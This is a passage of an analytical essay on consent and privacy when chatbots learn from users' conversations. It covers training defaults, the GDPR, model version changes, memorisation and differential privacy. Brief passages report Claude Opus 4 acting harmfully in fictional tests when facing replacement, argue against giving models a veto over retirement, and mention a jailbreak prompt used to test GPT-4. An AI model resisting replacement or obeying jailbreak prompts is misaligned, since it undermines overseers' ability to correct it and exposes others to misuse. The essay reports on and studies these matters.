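Christakis's summary that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default is therefore a little too strong for DeepSeek. Otherwise the findings match the Stanford study's and show how an opt-out can still fail one of the tests of consent.

Gemini's setting makes the choice less free, because people who refuse lose the convenience of returning to old chats to continue a piece of work. With ChatGPT and Grok, it can be unclear what a person has agreed to. If the woman has opted out but then clicks thumbs down on a wrong answer about migraines, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Her click was a complaint about one answer and is hard to read as agreement to share the rest.

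Details stored in an AI system's memory can also become training data. Christakis warns in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that these details also give human reviewers and advertisers new material. Users who think only about individual chats may not realise that their choice about training also covers a profile built from those chats.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in or sent feedback. It announced new terms in August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up with the terms and a switch for model training, which was on by default, according to Christakis. They had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

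The switch also controls how long Anthropic can keep new or resumed chats, which is five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Deleting a chat removes it from future training and overrides the five-year period, but it may not affect a training run already under way and can't affect a finished model.

The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used through those accounts. It did not apply to commercial customers, such as government and education customers, companies with Claude for Work, and developers who use Anthropic's API.

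Anthropic gave two main reasons. It expected the data to make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its safety systems more accurate, so that they would flag fewer harmless conversations. It argued that keeping data longer would help with both. It also promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and not to sell users' data to third parties. Cursor's experience makes the first reason plausible.

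Critics object mainly to the default. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) calls the update a "quiet change", and Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, advises people to opt out wherever they can. The word "quiet" seems unfair, because Anthropic emailed its users about the change, as Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) notes. Christakis also considers Anthropic's opt-out one of the more visible among the five services.

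The design of the pop-up is open to stronger criticism. A recital to the GDPR excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as forms of consent. A user who clicked "accept" without touching a switch that was already on did little more than leave a box ticked. Tying training to retention also makes the choice less specific, because users can't agree to training and keep the 30-day retention limit. Anthropic does better on free choice, since people who refuse can keep using Claude with no stated loss of features.

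In the United States, the way a company announces a change can matter as much as its content. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to use people's data for AI training, especially if the change applied to data collected under earlier promises. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by giving notice and not applying its new terms to old chats unless they were resumed. If the woman had discussed her migraines in 2024, when Anthropic's default was not to train, and added one question in 2026 with the training switch on, the whole conversation would come under the new terms. Asking for her consent again when she resumed the chat would solve this.

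The Commission can make companies delete both the personal data they have misused and the algorithms they built from it, and King and colleagues list three cases in which it did. At the time of their study, it had not done this to a large developer of language models.

### Legitimate interest

Consent is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data, and none ranks above the others. Another ground, legitimate interest, lets a company use the data without asking people if it has a good reason and their rights do not outweigh that reason. In the Stanford study, every company whose policies referred to the GDPR claimed this ground.

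The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should assess such a claim for AI models. The company has to pass three tests:

1. It must have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It must need the data, which means that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same purpose.
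3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

The chat about code could well pass the legitimate interest test. The developer wants to improve its coding model, and the study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The chat about migraines is much less likely to pass, because a developer can improve a coding model without it. Health information also has extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, so legitimate interest alone would not be enough. A vaguely worded interest may fail at the first step. For example, Wheeler quotes Anthropic's policy as citing an interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society", which is a good aim but hard to weigh against other interests.

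Much of the third test depends on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make people expect it. For models that adapt to their users, it suggests asking whether people knew they were supplying personal data for that purpose, and whether the data would change only their own service or the service for all customers. This distinction between personal and shared changes also matters for safety. The woman may expect the chatbot to remember her migraines the next time she asks for advice, but she has less reason to expect her account of them to influence its answers to strangers.

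A company can strengthen its case by adding safeguards beyond those the law requires. Normally, a person who objects to this kind of processing must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before processing begins. It also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to use their rights. That delay would be hard to fit into rapid live learning. A five-hour cycle like Composer's gives users almost no time to reconsider, so an opt-out would have to be available before the first interaction.

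In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an interim order against Meta, which planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The decision gives developers only limited support for training on chatbot conversations, because people who confide in a chatbot generally don't expect strangers to see what they write, as people who publish a post do.

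One advantage of legitimate interest over consent is that the company has to justify the training even if users never read anything. Its weakness is that the company makes the first assessment itself, and users may never learn how it weighed their interests.

### The EU's proposed clause on AI

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, would add a clause to the GDPR recognising that companies may develop and operate AI under legitimate interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) traces the clause through the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. A May 2026 draft moved it from the binding text to the explanatory notes. In September the Irish presidency put it back as Article 88 bis, and the Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October.

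The approved text would keep the three tests in force, as European Law Blog explains. Max Schrems therefore goes too far when he argues in *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the privacy group he founded, that the text amounts to "digital expropriation" and would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. European Law Blog instead warns that if legislators declare in advance that AI development is a legitimate aim, companies may no longer have to define their particular interest carefully, and regulators may become more lenient in the later steps. It also points out that "operation" covers the prompts people type into a finished system, including any details about other people.

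In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) defends the Commission's original version as a fair bargain in which developers would have gained a clearer legal basis and the public an unconditional right to object. The Council's October text restores the legal basis but, according to noyb, refers only to the existing, limited right to object. If noyb is right, the Council has kept the benefit to developers without the public's side of the bargain. The unconditional right would be the most useful thing for the European Parliament to restore. Parliament had not adopted a position as of 25 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and must do so before negotiations can start.

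### Opt-in or opt-out

Under an opt-in system, developers train on a user's chats only after the user agrees, while under an opt-out system they include the chats until the user objects. The choice of default matters because most people leave defaults alone, particularly when the setting has no visible effect on the product. King and colleagues want policymakers to require opt-in for this reason.

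The best argument for opt-out is that it yields more data from a wider range of people. Those who volunteer may be unusually technical or trusting, and a model trained on their chats could serve others less well. Microsoft makes a similar argument, telling users that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. This is a real drawback of opt-in, though neither the Stanford study nor Christakis measures it.

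If opt-out produces far more data than opt-in, much of the difference comes from people who never made a decision, and their silence is poor evidence that they agree. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, which Christakis cites, fewer than 29% accepted the use of chatbot data for training.

Opt-in is therefore the better default for the content of conversations. Developers could reduce its drawbacks by asking at a sensible moment, such as after a successful coding session, and only about that session. They could also pay volunteers from groups that would otherwise be missing. If a company uses opt-out, Christakis recommends keeping the training choice separate from chat history and retention, and ensuring that clicking a feedback button can't override it. Christakis also proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and little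 human access. This would protect people when they are most likely to confide something, without requiring them to find a setting beforehand.

### Hard cases

Even a perfect opt-in covers only the person who gives it. Suppose the woman mentions that her sister has just been diagnosed with cancer. She can't consent on her sister's behalf, and the developer has no practical way to ask the sister. Voice modes make this problem more common because they can pick up other people in the room. Google advises users to ask permission before recording others, which leaves getting consent to the user.

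For third parties, developers have to rely on legitimate interest or remove the information. Of the six developers in the Stanford study, only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. This helps, but the remaining details of a story can still identify someone. A chat that discusses another person's health, finances or relationships at length is better left out of training.

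An employer can decide whether a supplier may train on the company's business documents, but it can't simply consent for its staff. The EDPB's checklist gives employment as an example of an imbalance of power that can make consent invalid, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer that wants to contribute its staff's chats should therefore let each person refuse privately, or limit the contribution to material with no personal data. Commercial plans usually avoid the issue by excluding training, but it arises again when an employee uses a personal account for work. A programmer who opens the company's code in Claude Code through a Pro plan, with the training switch on, may be sharing material that only the employer had the right to share.

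Children may not understand what they are agreeing to, and the consequences can last long after they lose interest in the conversation. The GDPR lets people consent to data use by online services from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Below that age, a parent must authorise it. In 2025, King and colleagues found that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and that Microsoft did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate approach for minors, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on minors' chats. Anthropic did not allow users under 18 but did not verify users' ages, so it may have unknowingly trained on some children's chats.

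Legitimate interest is a weak legal basis for training on minors' chats. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could outweigh users' rights, particularly when the user was a child. The safest policy is to exclude minors' chats and treat an account as a minor's when there are good signs that it is.

Behavioural signals also complicate consent. When a programmer keeps one of Tab's suggestions, Cursor learns from it, but the programmer was only trying to finish a line of code. Tab handles too many requests for Cursor to ask about each one. Cursor could instead offer a single clear choice at the start, as long as it explains that keeping, changing or deleting an edit counts as feedback. More intrusive signals should require separate consent, because a customer who agrees to share accepted edits has not agreed to eye tracking.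 Chang and colleagues recorded workers' gaze, but those workers were paid participants in a study.

To train a model on whether users keep its code edits, a developer needs at least some of the surrounding code as well as each user's decision. That code may contain trade secrets, passwords or customers' names. A developer can count accepted edits without storing any code, and the count is enough to tell whether a new checkpoint is doing better than the last. Training on the edits requires users' permission to use both their decisions and the surrounding code.

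## Consent to a change in a system people already use

A user who switches off training keeps her conversations out of a chatbot's next version, but she still gets that version. The woman with migraines might never share a chat and still find that the chatbot's advice about headaches has become breezier because other people liked it that way. Agreeing to give data is separate from agreeing to use a changed system, and the training settings that Christakis compared cover only the first. Conversely, a programmer might be happy for Cursor to learn from accepted edits but want to keep the current model until a deadline has passed.

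Users have a good claim to be told about changes that affect how they use a system, to get an honest explanation, and to keep using the old version for some time while they adjust. A permanent right to refuse a change is much harder to justify, because it would require the developer to keep running versions with known faults.

### Notice, explanation, choice and refusal

| What a user might be owed | What the user gets | What it costs the developer |
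|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that the system has changed or is about to | Little money, but sometimes a delay |
| Explanation | An account of what behaves differently and why | Tests that compare the old and new versions |
| Choice of version | An older version for a limited period | The expense of running more than one version |
| Right to refuse | The current version for as long as the user wants it | The same expense with no end date, and any harm the old version does |

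Developers can easily notify users of a major release, but this is harder for a system like Composer, which can change several times a day. Few people would read that many messages, so a developer would have to send them only for changes that users are likely to notice and keep a public log of the rest. Explaining an update takes more work than announcing it because developers often don't know everything it changed. They can describe what they intended, but they have to look for side effects.

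According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A service that released three checkpoints a day and kept them all would be running about 90 after a month. Keeping one stable version available for a few months alongside the changing one would cost far less.

Old versions can also be less safe. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested two versions of GPT-4 on 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, using a well-known prompt designed to get round the model's rules. The March 2023 version answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. Anyone who refused the June update would have kept a model that was much easier to misuse. A user's informed choice of model deserves some weight if the model's faults harm only that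 user, but the user can't consent for other people whom a misused model might harm.

When advance notice would do too much harm, the developer should act first and explain promptly afterwards. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A month's warning would have prolonged the problem.

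### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In 2023 users had little idea when or how the models behind ChatGPT changed. Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped showing its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also answered only 22.1% of opinion survey questions, down from 97.6%.

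Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) and not capability (what it is able to do). Fine-tuning can easily change behaviour while leaving capability intact. The study's first version had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. The essay added 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking whether a number was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

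The figures above come from a later version of the study, which includes 500 composite numbers and still shows a large drop. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. The essay excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones that the March version could recognise, such as even numbers.

The coding results support the objection more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share of correct answers rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at these programming problems, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

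The objection is right about ability, but it matters less for consent, because people rely on how a system behaves. The essay acknowledges that a frustrated user will find little comfort in an ability that still exists but now needs different prompts. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes learning to trust a behaviour that then changes "without you knowing", so that the application built on it starts to misbehave. Overall scores can hide such changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

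### Pinned versions and release notes

Willison (2023), a software developer, thought the lack of release notes might be the most important part of the dispute. OpenAI's practice has since improved, more for businesses than for individuals.

Businesses that use OpenAI's API can pin a model version by naming a dated snapshot, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. The company also recommends a replacement and advises customers to run the same requests on both models before switching. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice instead of six when it announced that the last two dated GPT-4o text models would close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for the shorter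 period.

Customers who prefer the newest behaviour can use chat-latest, a label that is updated to point to the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for finished products. This arrangement is sensible because it lets customers choose between stability and frequent change.

People who use ChatGPT directly have less control. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes by date, but many entries only summarise the intended improvement. One from March 2026 describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant as improving its tone and reducing "teaser-style phrasing", but doesn't mention any tests for side effects or offer a way to keep the earlier version. The notice OpenAI gives before retiring a model also varies. In May 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Organisations can switch on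 selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

A better release note would list known regressions as well as improvements. It would also tell users whether their reactions had helped to train the new version, since consent would then concern the use of their data as well as the change itself.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

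The best-documented dispute over choice of version concerns the replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-5 was openly a new release, so the change falls outside the definition of lasting adaptation, but it shows how people respond when a system they depend on changes without their agreement.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed most users' access to the old model at the same time. Protests began within hours, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within a day. It brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

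In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever one the user had selected. Safety may justify such a switch, but it doesn't require hiding it. In notes from that October, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked. A visible label would be better, because answering on request helps only people who already suspect a change.

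On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now offered more control over tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is a reasonable argument against running it forever, though 0.1% of every 100 million users is still 100,000 people. The 15 days' notice is harder to defend, because chief executive Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*.

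Pinning could not fully solve the problem either. Developers could reach the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through a moving label until OpenAI removed the label on 17 February. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version, and that the most recent GPT-4o snapshot available was from November 2024.

### What the protesters wanted

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people wrote about losing a friend, and one who had used the model as a creative partner called its sudden loss a "huge blow to business".

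Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used it. Lai treats this as an association, and the sample is small (381 accounts).

Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories, and Wu has so far checked only part of that sorting. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 20% wanted more control over which model they used. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Both studies looked only at people who used the hashtag, so they can't show how ordinary users felt. They do show that many protesters objected to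 how OpenAI made the change as well as to losing the model.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is hard to interpret as evidence about consent. It shows that they relied on that particular model, not just on ChatGPT. They had learned how it responded and arranged work or routines around it, so continuing to pay after the switch did not mean that they accepted the replacement. But their attachment doesn't show that they had made an informed choice to accept the old model's faults. Altman said that some users missed GPT-4o's praise because nobody had ever supported them before. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal, in which case the fault itself helps produce the demand to keep the model.

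A company could misuse this argument to dismiss any complaint, and the argument is weak when applied to someone who only lost a reliable way of working. The fairest reading is that strong attachment makes sudden removal more harmful, which strengthens the case for early notice and a gradual transition. Attachment doesn't establish that the model is good for the people attached to it, or that the developer must offer it indefinitely.

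### Trials that users do not know about

A/B tests, like the one Cursor ran on Composer 1.5, make consent harder because each user sees only one version and may not know that another exists. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 release notes that it adjusts how long its reasoning models think before answering, based on "ongoing experiments" to balance quality and speed. On 10 January it shortened two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake, so people who had deliberately chosen longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

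People cannot consent to a particular trial without knowing about it, but they can agree in advance to a kind of trial while the developer keeps secret which version they will get. A developer could offer an opt-in setting that explains what its trials may vary, how long they last and what they will never change, then publish the results afterwards. As with opt-in training, the drawback is that volunteers may not be typical users.

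Companies already release changes to everyone without asking, and trying a change on a few people first limits the damage if it goes wrong. This is a good argument for unannounced tests of small changes that the developer already has reason to think harmless, such as a slightly different layout, but not for tests meant to find out whether a change hurts people. A company that wants to know whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely users more dependent should ask adults to take part and explain the risk. A trial also should not override a setting that someone has deliberately chosen.

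### The model's own preferences

Anthropic has considered whether a model should have some say in its own retirement. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that the company's constitution for Claude calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. One practical reason for these promises was that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had behaved in harmful ways when it faced replacement and had no other means of objecting.

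Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a blog, after the model's interview answers included an interest in sharing its "musings".

On the sceptical view, these interviews reveal very little about what a model wants, or whether it wants anything. A developer can train a model to welcome retirement or to protest against it, so the developer partly determines the answer before asking the question. Anthropic admits that context can bias the responses. Even if models do have interests, there is a strong reason not to give them a veto. Anthropic warns in its constitution that flawed training may give a model bad values without the model knowing, and that people must be able to correct them. A model with a veto could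 use it to preserve those values. Keeping the weights is worthwhile even on the sceptical view, since researchers can study old models and the company can bring one back if users need it.

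## Privacy: what a trained model retains about people

A company that keeps a model's old weights also keeps whatever those weights retain about people in the training data, including people who have since deleted their chats. Developers can use differential privacy to set a provable limit on how much shared weights retain about any one person. This lowers the model's quality somewhat, and the guarantee weakens each time the same person contributes to another update. The guarantee also doesn't cover memory stores, which are designed to hold facts about particular users.

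### Secrecy, leakage and setting

Privacy can mean at least three things here. Secrecy concerns who can open the developer's copies of stored chats. Leakage concerns whether someone can recover a person's details by using the trained model. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, concerns whether information stays within the setting where someone shared it. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), the theory judges a flow of information by people's roles, the purpose and the norms that apply, instead of sorting facts into public and private.

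A developer can provide one of these without another. Suppose it encrypts the chats of the woman with migraines, lets no employee read them and deletes them after 30 days, but trains a model on them first. Even if the stored chats stay secret, the model could later complete a stranger's sentence with her name and diagnosis. Conversely, a developer that never trains on chats can still expose them if a thief copies its database.

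In a third case, she asks an assistant with a memory feature to tell her manager that a report will be late, and the assistant adds that her migraines have got worse. She had told it this while asking for medical advice. Nobody broke into the memory store, and no training took place. The same sentence would have been appropriate in a message to her neurologist.

Some companies have made progress on keeping users' data secret. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Christakis describes, handles AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't read the data and the servers can't keep it afterwards. These protections don't prevent an AI assistant from making mistakes, such as writing the wrong email.

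### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a piece of text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Extraction is narrower, and means getting the model to output the text. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a precise definition, counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without an example x:

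mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)].

Here A is the training algorithm, S is a random training set that includes x, S′ is one that doesn't, and M measures how well the resulting model does on x. This definition isolates the effect of x, but training a frontier model many times to study one chat is too expensive. Researchers usually give a finished model the beginning of a training text instead and check whether it continues with the real ending.

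This test can produce false positives because a capable model can guess some endings it has not memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages written after its training ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had seen. The unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token endings, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

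Personal details are often short, so a model can sometimes guess them without having seen them in training. A model that completes "Maria" with a common surname has revealed very little. If it produces her ten-digit phone number, the number was almost certainly in its training data.

A model can also memorise text that is impractical to extract. Llama 3.1 70B assigned 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than the text's predictability could explain, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

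In early work from 2019, researchers inserted unusual sequences called canaries into training data and then extracted them from the model, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). Others soon extracted hundreds of real passages, some of them sensitive, with only ordinary access to a model. Later work found that memorisation increases with a model's size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

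Safeguards in commercial products have not eliminated the problem. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained varying amounts of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. But famous books probably appear many times in training data, so this is weak evidence that a model would reproduce a conversation that appeared only once in its training data.

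### Fine-tuning on personal records

Repetition is more likely in the smaller datasets that organisations use for fine-tuning, where one customer may appear in dozens of records. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in such a dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights, then gave each the text that came before a planted detail. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the details that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten repetitions but 61.7% at 50.

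In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models output patients' and doctors' names. This is compatible with Noor and colleagues' result, because they controlled the repetition and in one test used the same 50 details at every level, so little else could differ. In the hospital records, some of the most frequent names appeared in document headers, which didn't help with the task, and the model memorised them only when training used a much higher learning rate. Repetition raises the risk, but a hospital can't identify who is exposed just by counting how often names appear.

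The hospital names appeared only in the text the model read, not in the answers it was learning to write, so removing names from the answers is not enough. The study also shows why a baseline is necessary. Given the preceding text and the first letter of a name, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 11,754 matches with names somewhere in the dataset, but the original model produced 9,638 without ever having seen these private records.

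*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that after a model had become less likely to reveal personal details, further fine-tuning could make them easier to recover, even when the new training data didn't contain them. The details didn't become easier to recover from a comparison model that had never seen them. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passes a test for leaks will still pass after further training.

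### What memory stores reveal

Personal facts can leak from a memory store without being extracted from the model's weights. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users with values for 83 personal attributes, such as health conditions and family events. They mentioned these in ordinary chats and later questioned each assistant. ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the attributes and Claude 31.3%. On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the products' memory pages showed users.

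Deletion worked only partly. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, the average leakage rate was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. They chose uncommon values to make lucky guesses less likely, but an attribute such as relationship status has few possible values, so some of the counted leaks may still be guesses. The audit also used only two invented people and relied partly on a language model to judge the answers. Even so, the differences between products suggest that better deletion is possible.

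In a proof of concept, Gemini revealed 71% of the personal attributes at least once in emails to third parties, including a home address and a miscarriage. The test did not measure how often such leaks happen in normal use. The CIMemories benchmark checks more systematically whether an assistant uses each remembered fact only in tasks where it belongs. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* cites violation rates of up to 69% on frontier models. The failures also accumulate across tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had improperly revealed about 26% of the attributes at least once after 48 tasks, although special training kept the figure below 5%.

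Fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging what information is appropriate to share in a given context, even if the training data contains no privacy violations. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models such as GPT-4o mini on 3,000 office tasks. The assistant used a person's emails and files without asking in one version of the data, and asked first in the other. On 493 unrelated scenarios about sharing information, models trained on the first version lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average, while those trained on the second lost less than 1.5%. Training on real conversations, either empathetic chats or customer support, reduced accuracy by 17% to 24%. Scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the decline.

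Live learning might push models the same way, because users tend to like an assistant that does the task without delay. Checking a model's answers for private facts would catch many of the resulting leaks but not all. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that models that refused to reveal a secret could still leave statistical traces of it in harmless replies. It is more reliable to keep private facts out of the model's input when the task doesn't need them.

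### Differential privacy

Tests can find leaks in a finished model, but they can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Differential privacy limits what any attack on the model could reveal. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

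Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, including whether it recites a phone number. If ε is small, the model would have turned out much the same without that person. The term δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is close to zero, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the woman's chats were in the training data. Whatever the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39, so the probability can rise to at most 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. It can't fall below about 12%.

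| ε | Highest probability an observer who starts at 50% can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These limits hold even against an observer who knows everything else in the dataset, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, the table shows that the word "private" means little without a value of ε.

The guarantee protects the people who contribute data, but not necessarily everyone the data describes. If ten relatives each tell a chatbot about the sister's cancer, removing any one relative's chats would barely change what the model learns about her. She has no protection of her own unless the developer groups the data by the person it describes, which would be very difficult.

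### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in two places:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples and calculates a gradient g for each one, which is the adjustment to the weights that the example calls for.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C, replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), so no example can pull the weights too far.
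3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping limits how much one example can influence the model, and the noise hides whether that example was included. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Google trained VaultGemma on batches of about 518,000 sequences. The noise added for each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit, which is large compared with one sequence's contribution but tiny compared with the total from half a million sequences whose gradients agree.

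Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without added noise. Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models, but Gemma 3 1B reproduced 83.3% of the details that appeared 50 times, more than it did without clipping. When noise was added, at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced a planted detail in any of 9,600 tests. The combination also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about a third right. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and Gemma 2 2B's from 86.5% to 73.8%.

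### One example or one person

The guarantee in that experiment covered one training example at a time. If a person contributes k examples, the basic limit for that person is kε, and δ grows as well. A phone number that appeared 50 times therefore had a limit of 50 × 5 = 250, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The models protected the number against the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, but no theorem guarantees that they would resist a stronger attack.

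This gap is especially wide for conversations, because people return to the same subject. A developer that protects each message separately could truthfully report a small ε while the woman's 50 messages about migraines left her almost unprotected. Per-user protection treats everything she contributes as one unit. The program combines her gradients, clips the total and adds enough noise to hide her whole contribution. This usually means using less of each heavy user's data or accepting more noise, but it matches what people probably think a privacy guarantee means.

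### Losses across many updates

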